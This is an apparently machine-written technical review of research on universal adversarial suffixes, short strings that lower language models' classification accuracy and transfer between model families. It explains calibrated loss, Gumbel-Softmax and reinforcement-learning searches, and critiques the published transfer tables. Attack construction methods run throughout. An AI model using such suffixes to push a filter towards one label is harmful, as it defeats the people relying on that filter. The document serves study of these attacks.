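# Transfer of adversarial triggers between language-model families, and calibrated confidence as a measure of attack

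## Triggers, label scoring and the two meanings of calibration

An adversarial trigger is a short, fixed string of text that makes a language model answer many different inputs wrongly when added to them. A trigger placed after the input is called a suffix. The string is often gibberish. Its effect depends on how a particular model turns text into probabilities, so there is no obvious reason that a trigger found on one model should work on another, especially one from a different family (a line of models with its own developer, architecture and training data). If it does, an attacker can prepare the string on a freely available model and then use it against a system whose inner workings only the company can see.

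Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) gave the standard definition of a universal trigger in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. It is a sequence of tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads) that pushes the model towards one chosen prediction when added to any input from a dataset. They put the same three unrelated words in front of every positive movie review in a test set, and a sentiment classifier's accuracy on those reviews fell from 86.2% to 29.1%. "Universal" means that the attacker uses the same string on every input, not that it always succeeds.

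A looser definition, also recorded in *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021), requires only a large drop in accuracy, whichever wrong answer the model gives. Two studies from December 2025 have this aim, and both look for suffixes of four to ten tokens that lower accuracy on several tasks at once. Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, searched with gradients, while *Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models* (2025) describes a search by reinforcement learning.

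Most attacks on text classifiers instead edit one input at a time. TextFooler, a standard method described in *destroR* (2025), ranks the words of a text by their importance to the prediction and replaces the important ones with synonyms. The edits fool the model on that text but are of no use on the next. *FlipJev* (2026) compares the two approaches on typed decision models, which return probabilities for options set by a developer and write no text. In one comparison, a single suffix flipped the decision on 63% of held-out documents, while a separate search for each document flipped 5%. Across nine datasets combined, the suffixes flipped 43%. The separate search also needs new queries for every document, while the fixed suffix needs none on the document it attacks. However, human readers can easily spot many universal triggers, as *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (2022) points out.

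### Who can see what

The seen model is the one used to search for the trigger, and the target model is the one used to test it. If the target was not used in the search, any effect the trigger has on it is transfer. Both December studies use three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama-1.1B. They search for a suffix on one model and test it on all three.

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how changing a token in the trigger would change the loss. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Transfer requires even less access, because an attacker can reuse a finished trigger from another model without first querying the target. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists black-box attacks and transferability under separate headings in its taxonomy of attacks. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues combined white-box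 and black-box access by taking gradients from two models and holding out a third as a black box.

The term "black box" also covers quite different interfaces. *Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models* calls its seen model a black-box reward oracle because the search sends it candidate suffixes and does not change its parameters. But the reward depends on the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, which an interface that returned only a written answer would not provide.

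### A language model as a classifier

A language model takes a string of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. To use it as a classifier, a tester puts the input in a prompt, adds an answer prefix such as "The answer is:", and reads the probabilities of the label words. The label with the highest probability is the model's answer. The prompt contains no solved examples in a zero-shot test and four in a four-shot test.

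Take the review "A warm, funny film that never drags", whose correct label is positive. Suppose that after the prefix the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.30 and "Positive" 0.10. These are two label surfaces, two spellings of one label, and the December studies add them up, so the label scores 0.40. Suppose the surfaces of the negative label add up to 0.10. The other half of the probability lies on words that are no label at all. Now add either of two triggers, a weak one and a strong one (every number here is invented):

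| Input | Positive | Negative | Answer | Log-probability of the correct label | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review alone | 0.40 | 0.10 | positive | −0.92 | 0.92 |
| Review and weak trigger | 0.25 | 0.20 | positive | −1.39 | 1.39 |
| Review and strong trigger | 0.15 | 0.25 | negative | −1.90 | 1.90 |

Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the model's answer matches the correct label. If the model gets 90 of 100 reviews right without a trigger and 60 right with the strong trigger added to each, accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.60, a change of −0.30. On the single review in the table, only the strong trigger lowers accuracy, because the others don't change the answer.

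The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label, so a probability of 0.40 gives −0.92. It is never above zero, and it falls as that probability falls. Cross-entropy is the same number with the sign reversed, so a higher value is worse. Averaged over a test set, either number shows the effect of the weak trigger, which cut the correct label's probability by more than a third without changing accuracy. A trigger test that reports a confidence score alongside accuracy can therefore detect damage that has not yet caused wrong answers.

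### The five tasks

Both December studies test their suffixes on the same five datasets, all of them in English and all with two possible answers. Three belong to the GLUE benchmark, which Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, assembled from existing collections:

- SST-2 asks whether a sentence from a movie review is positive or negative.
- RTE asks whether one statement follows from another.
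- MRPC asks whether two sentences from online news mean the same thing.
- BoolQ asks for a yes or no to a question that somebody typed into Google, given a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer.
- PIQA gives a practical goal and two solutions, and asks which is the sensible one: to make an outdoor pillow, should you blow into a tin can or a trash bag?

A model can score well above 50% on some of these tasks by giving the same answer every time, without reading the input. In MRPC, 68% of the pairs are paraphrases, so a model that answers yes to every pair is right about 68% of the time. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports that 62% of the answers in its training set are yes. *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) reports that chance is 50% and that always giving the more common answer scores barely higher. An accuracy of 0.70 is therefore almost 20 points above this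 baseline on PIQA, but only about two points above it on MRPC.

### Contextual calibration

Models lean towards particular labels before they have read the input. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, favoured answers that were common among the solved examples in the prompt, answers near the end of the prompt, and words that were frequent in its training text. On a topic dataset with fourteen equally common classes, it chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

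Zhao and colleagues measured the model's bias toward one label and corrected for it. They gave GPT-3 a prompt with two solved reviews and the string "N/A" in place of a third. An unbiased model would have split its probability evenly between Positive and Negative, but GPT-3 put 61.8% on Positive. They then divided each label's probability by its probability under "N/A" and took the label with the highest result as the answer. Suppose a real review gets 0.55 for Positive and 0.45 for Negative. Positive has the higher raw score, but after the division it scores 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 and Negative scores 0.45/0.382 = 1.18, so the answer becomes Negative. This method, called contextual calibration, raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

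In logarithms the division becomes a subtraction, and that is how the December studies write it. For a label *y* and an input *x*,

$$\text{calibrated score}(y \mid x) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid \text{null}),$$

where the null prompt consists of the answer prefix alone. If the positive label has a probability of 0.05 after a bare "The answer is:" and 0.40 once the review stands in front, its calibrated score is ln 0.40 − ln 0.05 = 2.08. The review made that label eight times as likely as it was beforehand. Soor and colleagues call the average of this score over the correct labels the mean calibrated log-likelihood, and both studies build the loss or reward that drives their search on the same comparison.

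They borrow the idea with two changes. First, their null prompt keeps only the answer prefix, whereas Zhao and colleagues kept the whole prompt and blanked out only the input, because the lean depends on the examples, their order and the format. The shorter prompt measures how likely the label words are after the prefix, so any lean that comes from the rest of the prompt stays in the score. Second, Zhao and colleagues used the corrected scores to choose the answer, while *Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models* uses the raw scores. Its correction therefore affects the reward and the reported confidence, but not whether an answer counts as right.

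The choice of blank also affects the estimate. In tasks with two texts, the model can treat "N/A" in both slots as a matching pair, and *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports that this pushes the estimate towards "entailment". The bare prefix avoids this problem, but only because it omits the whole task, including the pair of texts.

### Statistical calibration

In the older sense of the word, a model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions, each made at a confidence of 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct if the model is calibrated. Confidence here means the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer. With label words, one first rescales the label probabilities to add up to one, so the movie review's 0.40 and 0.10 become 0.80 and 0.20, and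 the confidence is 0.80.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts *n* answers into *M* groups by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in group *m*. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at a confidence of 0.9 and gets 70 right, and gives another 100 at 0.6 and gets 60 right. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.1.

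A model's ECE can change while its answers stay the same. Temperature scaling, a common way to correct calibration, divides all of a model's raw scores by one number, which changes its confidence but not its accuracy (*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 2021). A low ECE on ordinary inputs does not guarantee a low ECE on hostile ones, and this matters more to anyone who relies on the probabilities that an interface returns. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that ECE rose steeply in decision models under attack.

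### A model can pass one test and fail the other

Zhao and colleagues warned in a footnote that their goal was distinct from statistical calibration. Two hypothetical models show how much these goals can differ.

The first model, given a null prompt, assigns a probability of 0.5 to positive and 0.5 to negative, so contextual calibration has no bias toward either label to remove. The model then labels 100 reviews, each with a confidence of 0.95, and gets 70 right. Its ECE is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25, which is very poor.

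The second model's output on the MRPC test doesn't depend on the sentences. It assigns a probability of 0.68 to "yes" and 0.32 to "no" on every pair, and also on the null prompt, so it always answers "yes". If 68 of 100 pairs are paraphrases, it is right on 68 of them at a confidence of 0.68, and its ECE is zero. Its calibrated score is also zero on every pair, for either label (ln 0.68 − ln 0.68, or ln 0.32 − ln 0.32), because the input doesn't change the probabilities. The model is perfectly calibrated in the statistical sense, but removing its strong prior, as contextual calibration does, leaves no evidence for either label.

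The December studies define their scores in the contextual sense of calibration, but they do not use the term consistently. Soor and colleagues write that high accuracy with a low calibrated log-likelihood means predictions that are "correct but not well-calibrated". That does not follow in the statistical sense, since the second model has a very poor calibrated score even though its confidence matches its accuracy exactly. *Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models* likewise describes Qwen2-1.5B as having "well-calibrated confidence" based on its accuracy and calibrated loss. Neither study reports an ECE. When a suffix lowers the calibrated score in their experiments, the correct label has lost support, but the studies did not measure whether the model also became overconfident in its wrong answers.

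## How a trigger is searched for with a calibrated loss

A search for a trigger needs a score that rises as a candidate string does more damage. Soor and colleagues use the cross-entropy of the correct label minus the loss under the null prompt, because they argue that the model's existing lean towards some labels would otherwise hide the suffix's own effect. *Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Calibrated Reward* (2025) makes the same subtraction for the same reason. The subtraction comes from earlier work on choosing between answers, where it had a much larger effect than it has in a trigger search.

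### Where the null term comes from

A model's bias towards a label is often a simple shift. Zhao and colleagues describe a sentiment prompt with which GPT-3 labelled too many reviews positive. Raising the threshold for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy on the validation reviews, because the model's scores still separated good reviews from bad ones but the bias had moved the dividing line. The shift also depends heavily on the prompt. Swapping the order of two solved examples cut a small GPT-3 model's accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

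Contextual calibration uses an input without content to estimate the shift and then undoes it, but the estimate is imperfect. *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models* (2022) reports that in four-shot tests of Bloom, an open multilingual model, contextual calibration raised average accuracy from 71.7% to 75.9% but lowered accuracy on one dataset from 72.2% to 70.4%.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe a second problem. Ask a model what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and offer "whirlpool bath" and "puddle" among the answers. The model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which is right but not on the list. Different wordings of one idea compete for a fixed amount of probability, so a rare wording of the right answer can lose to a common wording of a wrong one. Their remedy is to divide each answer's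 probability by its probability after a short piece of text that fits the task:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

On one dataset that short text was "? the answer is:", which is nearly identical to the answer prefix in the December studies. The null prompt in those studies is therefore closer to this method than to contextual calibration.

The division raised the accuracy of a mid-sized GPT-3 model on SST-2 from 54.5% to 80.0%. On BoolQ, it lowered a smaller GPT-3 model's accuracy from 58.5% with raw probabilities to 53.5%, while a score that ignored the question and the passage got 62.2%. Holtzman and colleagues attributed this to the questions being too hard for the models.

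*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that competition between wordings cannot change the answer if the total probability on strings other than the answer choices is smaller than the gap between the top two choices. In the invented movie review above, half the probability lay on words that were not labels, and the gap between the labels was 0.30, so competition could have changed the answer. The December studies address part of this competition by counting several surface forms for each label.

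### Building the calibrated cross-entropy

To score a suffix on one example, the search builds a sequence from four parts: the input in the format the model expects, the suffix, the answer prefix, and one surface of the correct label. It then reads the probability of only the label's tokens. If a surface has several tokens, the search adds their losses.

The null sequence contains only the answer prefix and the label surface. Write δ for the suffix and *s* for a surface. The calibrated loss of that surface is its cross-entropy in the full sequence minus its cross-entropy in the null sequence:

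$$a_s = -\log p(s \mid x,\delta) + \log p(s \mid \text{null})$$

This is the calibrated score with its sign reversed, so a negative value means that the input has made the surface more likely.

Both studies then combine the surfaces of the correct label, *S(y)*, into the calibrated cross-entropy, or CalCE:

$$\text{CalCE} = -\log \sum_{s \in S(y)} e^{-a_s} = -\log \sum_{s \in S(y)} \frac{p(s \mid x,\delta)}{p(s \mid \text{null})}$$

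The search looks for the suffix that makes the average of this number over many examples as large as possible. The formula is a soft minimum: the surface with the lowest loss dominates it, though the others still count. Take the two surfaces of the movie review, which had probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, and split the null probability of 0.05 between them (the numbers are again invented):

| Surface | Probability given the input | Probability under the null prompt | Ratio | Calibrated loss |
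|---|---|---|---|---|
| "positive" | 0.30 | 0.04 | 7.5 | −2.01 |
| "Positive" | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 | −2.30 |

The ratios add up to 17.5, so CalCE is −ln 17.5 = −2.86. Now suppose that a suffix cuts the probability of "Positive" from 0.10 to 0.001 and leaves that of "positive" unchanged. The model will still answer correctly. A plain average of the two losses would rise by 2.30, and it would keep rising without limit as that probability approached zero. CalCE rises by only 0.83, and it can't rise by more than 0.85 unless the suffix also suppresses "positive", which still contributes 7.5 to the sum.

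The soft minimum emphasises the surface with the lowest loss, which is the one the suffix has damaged least. Soor and colleagues describe it the opposite way, as emphasising the surface that is easiest to attack. The surface with the lowest loss is the one whose probability is highest relative to its null probability, which need not be the most probable one. In the table, "positive" is three times as probable as "Positive" but has the lower ratio.

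The reported confidence score, CalLogP, instead adds up the surfaces' probabilities before dividing, which gives the 2.08 calculated earlier rather than 2.86. With a single surface per label, the two numbers differ only in sign.

### What the null term changes in the search

The null sequence does not contain the suffix, so the suffix cannot change its probability. With one surface per label, the null term is therefore a constant with zero gradient, and a gradient-based search takes the same steps with or without it. Calibration shifts the loss by the same amount for every suffix, so the same suffix still maximizes it.

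With several surfaces, the null probabilities do affect the search, because they sit inside the sum. Differentiating CalCE gives

$$\nabla\,\text{CalCE} = -\sum_{s} w_s\, \nabla \log p(s \mid x,\delta), \qquad w_s = \frac{p(s \mid x,\delta)/p(s \mid \text{null})}{\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid x,\delta)/p(s' \mid \text{null})}$$

Without calibration, the loss would be the negative logarithm of the summed probabilities, and each surface would have a weight proportional to its probability. For the movie review, "positive" would have a weight of 0.75 and "Positive" 0.25. With calibration, the weights are 7.5/17.5 = 0.43 and 10/17.5 = 0.57. Calibration changes the gradient only by shifting weight from one spelling of the correct label to another.

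This weighting can focus the search on spellings that hardly affect the model's answer. If a third surface, "POSITIVE", has a probability of 0.002 after the review and 0.0001 under the null prompt, its ratio is 20. It then takes 53% of the weight, although it holds half a percent of the label's probability and so barely changes the summed raw probabilities that determine the answer. The weighting might still improve transfer, because another model may prefer a different spelling and a suffix that suppresses all of them might transfer better. Neither study tested this by running its search without the null term or with a single surface.

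Zhao and colleagues divided every label's probability by its null probability, which could change which label scored highest. CalCE also uses a null term, but it includes only the correct label, so it cannot correct a lean towards "yes" over "no" in the same way. Suppose a suffix pushes a model towards "no" on every BoolQ question. The loss rises on questions whose answer is "yes" and falls on the rest. Since "yes" is the more common answer, the average loss can rise, and the null term does not penalize the suffix for this.

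A suffix can also raise CalCE without changing any answers, by moving probability from both labels to unrelated words. If the review's probabilities of 0.40 for positive and 0.10 for negative fall to 0.08 and 0.02, the cross-entropy of the correct label rises by ln 5 = 1.61, but the answer is still positive. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) avoids this with a loss based on the margin, the gap between the model's score for the correct label and its score for the strongest rival. The loss falls to zero once the rival leads by a set amount, and only changes that bring a wrong answer closer reduce it.

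### Searching with blended tokens

Both December studies searched for suffixes of 4, 6 and 10 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even four positions allow about 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> suffixes, too many to try. Gradients don't help directly, because there is no small step from one token to another. To make gradients usable, Soor and colleagues let the model read blends of tokens during the search.

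They keep a table of scores *W*, with one row for each position in the suffix and one column for each token in the vocabulary. At every step they add random noise *g* from a Gumbel distribution, divide by a temperature τ, and turn each row into probabilities:

$$P_{k,v} = \frac{\exp\big((W_{k,v}+g_{k,v})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{u}\exp\big((W_{k,u}+g_{k,u})/\tau\big)}$$

A language model represents each token as a vector, called an embedding. At position *k* the model receives the average of all the embeddings, weighted by the probabilities in row *k* of the table. This average can change by small amounts, so the gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to adjust every score in the table. Each step uses 32 examples drawn from all five tasks and leaves the model's parameters fixed. When the search ends, the highest-scoring token in each row goes into the suffix.

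The temperature τ controls how closely the blends resemble real tokens. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) explains that each row puts all its weight on one token as τ approaches zero and spreads it evenly as τ grows. Soor and colleagues lower τ only from 1.0 to 0.9, which hardly sharpens the weights. A token twice as likely as its rival at 1.0 is about 2.2 times as likely at 0.9. Unless the scores grow far apart, the model may still be receiving blends at the end of the search, and a suffix of real tokens may not have the same effect.

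However, if the temperature is too low, the derivatives almost vanish because the rows are each close to a single token, as *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes for a similar relaxation. Guo and colleagues, who had earlier used Gumbel–Softmax to attack one text at a time, dealt with the mismatch after the search by drawing many texts of real tokens from the final probabilities and trying them on the model until one fooled it. Soor and colleagues describe taking only the top token in each row.

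Without restrictions, the search could put a wrong answer directly into the suffix. Soor and colleagues block label words, non-English characters and control symbols by setting their scores to minus infinity before computing the probabilities. As printed, however, the formula uses the original scores instead of the blocked ones to select the final tokens, so it does not strictly rule out label words. The reinforcement-learning study does not describe such a mask.

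Two further terms are meant to keep the search from settling too early or on a very odd string. The entropy *H* measures how widely each row spreads its probability, and Soor and colleagues want it to stay high at first so that the search tries many tokens. The fluency penalty *F* is the average negative log-probability of the suffix's tokens under the model, so an unlikely string has a high penalty. With a weight λ for each, the full loss reads

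$$\mathcal{L}(W) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\text{CalCE}_i - \lambda_H H + \lambda_F F$$

where *B* is the number of examples in the step. These signs do not fit together. Minimising the loss keeps entropy high and the suffix fluent, as intended, but it also lowers CalCE, which helps the model get the answer right. Maximising it raises CalCE but makes the rows collapse early and rewards unlikely strings. A minus sign in front of CalCE, with the whole loss then minimised, would make all three terms agree.

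This is probably a misprint. The study elsewhere describes maximising CalCE, and its suffixes do lower accuracy, so the attack itself must have optimised in the right direction. But the equation doesn't show whether the entropy and fluency terms served their purpose or worked against it.

Another problem with the fluency term is that its gradient is usually zero. Soor and colleagues compute the term on the top token of each row, and a tiny change in the scores rarely changes those tokens. Unless the code contains a workaround that the study doesn't mention, the penalty added to the loss but didn't guide the search. Guo and colleagues computed their fluency penalty on the blends, where it has a useful gradient.

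### Searching with a reward

The reinforcement-learning study also uses a table with a row for each position, but its model receives only real tokens. The table is a policy, which in reinforcement learning means a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The search samples one token for each position from this policy, inserts the resulting suffix into a batch of prompts, computes a reward, and makes the tokens of suffixes that earn high rewards more likely.

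The reward is CalCE with two deductions, one for a suffix to which the model assigns low probability and one for a policy that has moved far from choosing all tokens equally. The search subtracts a moving average of past rewards on the same task from each new reward to get the suffix's advantage. If the average is −2.5 and a new suffix has a reward of −2.0, its advantage is 0.5, and the update raises the probability of its tokens.

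The fluency penalty works here because a reward needs no gradient through the choice of tokens. The deduction for leaving the uniform policy doesn't change the update on average, because it depends on the policy rather than the particular suffix and so lowers the reward of every suffix drawn from one policy by the same amount. The same holds for the null term when a label has one surface. A separate entropy bonus, added outside the reward, does push the policy to keep trying different tokens.

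The study names Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, as its method for updating the table. PPO compares the probability of an action under the new policy with its probability under the old one. Call this ratio *r* and the advantage *A*. The standard objective, as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) sets it out, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\big]$$

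The clip function keeps the ratio within a narrow range. With ε at 0.2, once a good suffix's probability has risen from 1% to 1.2%, raising it further in that update does not increase the objective. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced the limit because the objective would otherwise lead to excessively large updates.

The reinforcement-learning study gives only the average of *rA*, without the clipping. Its review of earlier work mentions the clipped objective, so the code may well have used it, and an optional penalty for moving away from the old policy could have a similar effect. Implementing the equations as printed, without that penalty, would omit the safeguard that distinguishes PPO from a plain policy-gradient method.

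The policy draws each token independently, so its table cannot directly record that two tokens work well only as a pair. It can only make each token likely in its own position and discard the alternatives. The table of Soor and colleagues has the same limitation. The reinforcement-learning search ran for 200 updates with batches of 32, while *FlipJev* later allowed 5,000 candidate suffixes per dataset in its own black-box search.

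### Searching by replacing tokens

The older method of Wallace and colleagues uses neither blends nor a null term. The attack targets one chosen wrong label, such as "negative" for positive reviews, so the search lowers the loss of that label instead of raising the loss of the correct one.

The search starts from a trigger such as "the the the" and puts it in front of a batch of inputs. It then computes the average gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding $e_i$ of each trigger token. For every possible replacement with embedding $e'$, the product

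$$(e' - e_i)^{\top}\, \nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}$$

estimates how much the loss would change. This takes one multiplication of vectors per vocabulary token, which is cheaper than running the model. The estimate assumes that the loss changes along a straight line, and that can be badly wrong over the distance between two tokens. So the search takes the best candidates for each position, 20 for example, tries them in the actual trigger, and keeps those with the lowest measured loss. Trying several candidates instead of trusting the top estimate improved the results greatly. Keeping several partial triggers alive at once, known as beam search, made little difference in classification but helped a good deal in reading comprehension.

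Wallace and colleagues also had to block obvious solutions, so they excluded a list of sentiment words from the trigger. In their sentiment attack, a one-word trigger lowered accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and a ten-word trigger lowered it to 13%.

Both December studies use this method as a baseline, but Soor and colleagues describe a different version, which moves the embeddings along the gradient, replaces each with the nearest real token, and repeats. They don't mention testing a list of candidates. Wallace and colleagues had tested a very similar procedure and chose the straight-line estimate because it converged faster. When the calibrated search beats this baseline, part of the margin may come from the use of a weaker version of the older method, so it cannot be credited to calibration alone.

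## Accuracy lost when a trigger moves between Qwen2, Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama

Soor and colleagues report that a suffix found on one model "transfers effectively to others", and their tables show accuracy falling on models not used in the search. But several of the largest drops occur on tasks where the target model was probably giving the same answer to every input before the attack. A model that does this can lose much accuracy only by switching to the other answer.

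Both December studies use the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2 and the chat version of TinyLlama. They search for suffixes on the training part of each dataset and test them on the validation part. Soor and colleagues report suffixes from Qwen2 only, tested with no solved examples in the prompt and with four. *Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Calibrated Reward* reports suffixes from each of the three models, but tests them only without examples. It also puts the prompt in a chat template for TinyLlama, an instruction template for Qwen2 and plain text for Phi-1.5, so the text around a suffix changes when the suffix moves to another model.

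Every search used all five tasks, so the studies test transfer to new models and new inputs but not to new tasks. Soor and colleagues nevertheless list "unseen tasks" among their contributions.

The models differ greatly in how well they do without a suffix. Each cell gives the accuracy of Qwen2, Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama, in that order:

| Study and prompt | SST-2 | RTE | MRPC | BoolQ | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
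| Gradient search, zero-shot | 0.91 / 0.71 / 0.45 | 0.83 / 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.77 / 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.74 / 0.69 / 0.49 | 0.64 / 0.48 / 0.55 |
| Gradient search, four-shot | 0.76 / 0.73 / 0.86 | 0.83 / 0.53 / 0.52 | 0.79 / 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.71 / 0.41 | 0.65 / 0.48 / 0.48 |
| Reinforcement learning, zero-shot | 0.89 / 0.70 / 0.50 | 0.83 / 0.52 / 0.53 | 0.74 / 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.70 / 0.69 / 0.52 | 0.65 / 0.50 / 0.53 |

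Only Qwen2 is clearly competent on most of the tasks. Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama are near chance on RTE and PIQA, and on MRPC they do about as well as a model that always answers yes.

### From Qwen2 to the other two models

These are the changes in accuracy that Soor and colleagues report for suffixes of 4, 6 and 10 tokens, in that order, all found on Qwen2:

| Target model and prompt | SST-2 | RTE | MRPC | BoolQ | PIQA |
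|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, zero-shot | −0.172, −0.164, −0.117 | −0.055, −0.008, −0.016 | −0.281, −0.148, −0.242 | −0.164, −0.125, −0.109 | −0.063, −0.055, −0.047 |
| Qwen2, four-shot | −0.298, −0.282, −0.127 | −0.179, −0.139, −0.056 | −0.373, −0.460, −0.290 | −0.298, −0.282, −0.127 | −0.083, −0.083, −0.032 |
| Phi-1.5, zero-shot | −0.289 (all three) | −0.141 (all three) | −0.453 (all three) | −0.008, −0.141, −0.055 | −0.008 (all three) |
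| Phi-1.5, four-shot | −0.238, −0.242, −0.222 | −0.036, −0.044, −0.040 | 0.000 (all three) | −0.079, −0.103, −0.071 | −0.008 (all three) |
| TinyLlama, zero-shot | −0.023 (all three) | −0.094, −0.094, 0.000 | −0.406, −0.352, −0.328 | −0.141, −0.133, −0.016 | −0.031, −0.031, −0.078 |
| TinyLlama, four-shot | −0.071, −0.071, −0.040 | −0.052, −0.048, −0.032 | −0.385, −0.246, −0.389 | −0.071, −0.071, −0.040 | −0.028, −0.016, −0.012 |

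Averaged over tasks and lengths, the zero-shot accuracy loss is 0.12 on Qwen2, 0.12 on TinyLlama and 0.19 on Phi-1.5. It would be odd for a suffix to harm a model it was never fitted to more than the one it was fitted to. MRPC accounts for much of this. Without it, the averages are 0.09 on Qwen2, 0.06 on TinyLlama and 0.13 on Phi-1.5.

On Qwen2, the four-token suffix lowers zero-shot accuracy the most on all five tasks, even though longer suffixes give the search more token combinations to try. Soor and colleagues attribute this to saturation and occasional instability.

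### How many inputs the changes represent

Soor and colleagues do not give the size of their test sets, but they probably tested 128 inputs per task without examples and 252 with them. All 45 zero-shot changes are multiples of 1/128, rounded to three places, although only about one in eight three-place decimals is such a multiple. All 45 four-shot changes are likewise multiples of 1/252. A test set of 252 would make sense if they started with 256 inputs and used four as the solved examples.

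Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, lists 408 pairs in MRPC's validation set, so the zero-shot test would have used fewer than a third of them. A change of −0.023, as for TinyLlama on SST-2, then amounts to three sentences, and a change of −0.008 to one input.

Soor and colleagues write that they repeated every experiment in three trials, but the table probably shows a single run, or three runs with identical results. Every zero-shot change in it is a multiple of 1/128. An average over three trials of 128 inputs would be a multiple of 1/384, and only about a third of those are also multiples of 1/128. The table doesn't include the spread between trials.

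The numbers in the reinforcement-learning study have only two decimals, which is too coarse for the same inference.

### A switch from one constant label to the other

On four of the five tasks, three different suffixes change Phi-1.5's zero-shot accuracy by exactly the same amount. This would be unlikely if each suffix confused the model about particular inputs. A simple explanation would be that each suffix makes Phi-1.5 give one label to every input, so that accuracy depends only on how many inputs in the sample have that label.

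The counts on MRPC fit this explanation. An accuracy of 0.73 means 93 or 94 correct answers out of 128, and a change of −0.453 means 58 fewer. If Phi-1.5 had 93 right before the attack, it had 35 right afterwards. A model that switched from answering yes to every pair to answering no to every pair would produce these counts on a sample with 93 paraphrases. Paraphrases would then make up 73% of the sample, close to the 68% in the full dataset.

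The count for RTE is less ambiguous, because only 73 correct answers out of 128 round to 0.57. The change of −0.141 means 18 fewer correct answers, which leaves 55, and 73 and 55 again add up to 128. TinyLlama has the same clean accuracy as Phi-1.5 on both tasks, which is what we would see if both models always gave the more common answer.

This is still an inference from totals, because neither study reports how often each model chose each label. A model that gave a mix of labels could also get 35 pairs right. But two exact complements, each repeated under three suffixes, are unlikely to occur by chance.

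If the inference is right, Phi-1.5 had no skill at MRPC even without a suffix, and the 45-point loss measures how unbalanced the sample was. On a sample with 35 paraphrases and 93 other pairs, the same switch from yes to no would have raised accuracy from 0.27 to 0.73.

This still counts as transfer, because a suffix found on Qwen2 would have changed all 128 answers of a model that the search never used. The transferred effect seems to be a push towards one label, strong enough to override the model's default. That could matter a great deal to somebody who uses the model as a filter, since an attacker may only need the filter to answer no. But the result is little evidence of whether the suffix can stop a model from understanding an input that it would otherwise understand.

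SST-2 is a better test of that on Phi-1.5. Its clean accuracy of 0.71 means 91 of the 128 sentences were correct, and all three suffixes reduce that to 54. TinyLlama's clean accuracy of 0.45 means 57 or 58 were correct, and the suffixes lower the count by three. If the clean count was 57, TinyLlama also ends at 54, which again suggests that both models give a constant label under the suffixes, one that is correct for 54 sentences. Always giving the other label would then get 74 right. Phi-1.5 scored above that without a suffix, so its answers depended to some extent on the sentences, and the suffixes removed that dependence. TinyLlama was already below 74, so it had no such ability to lose.

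With four examples in the prompt, TinyLlama becomes good at SST-2, with an accuracy of 0.86, which would make it the most useful target in the table. The suffixes lower its accuracy by only 0.071, 0.071 and 0.040. However, the BoolQ row for TinyLlama has the same three accuracy changes. Qwen2's accuracy changes with four examples are also the same for SST-2 and BoolQ (−0.298, −0.282 and −0.127). Six matching pairs look like a copying error rather than chance, particularly as two of the three confidence changes on TinyLlama also match. Readers can't tell from the table which task the numbers belong to.

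### Whether examples in the prompt protect the model

Soor and colleagues conclude that solved examples partly protect a model. They argue that a model without examples relies heavily on its existing bias towards certain labels, which a suffix can exploit. Examples, they say, anchor the model to the task, so it relies less on this bias and the suffix has less to exploit. They add that the suffix disrupts a zero-shot prediction "before it can benefit from few-shot demonstrations".

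The results on the two target models partly agree. Accuracy falls less with examples in 19 of the 30 combinations of target model, task and suffix length, and more in eight. In the other three, all for Phi-1.5 on PIQA, it falls by practically the same amount with and without examples.

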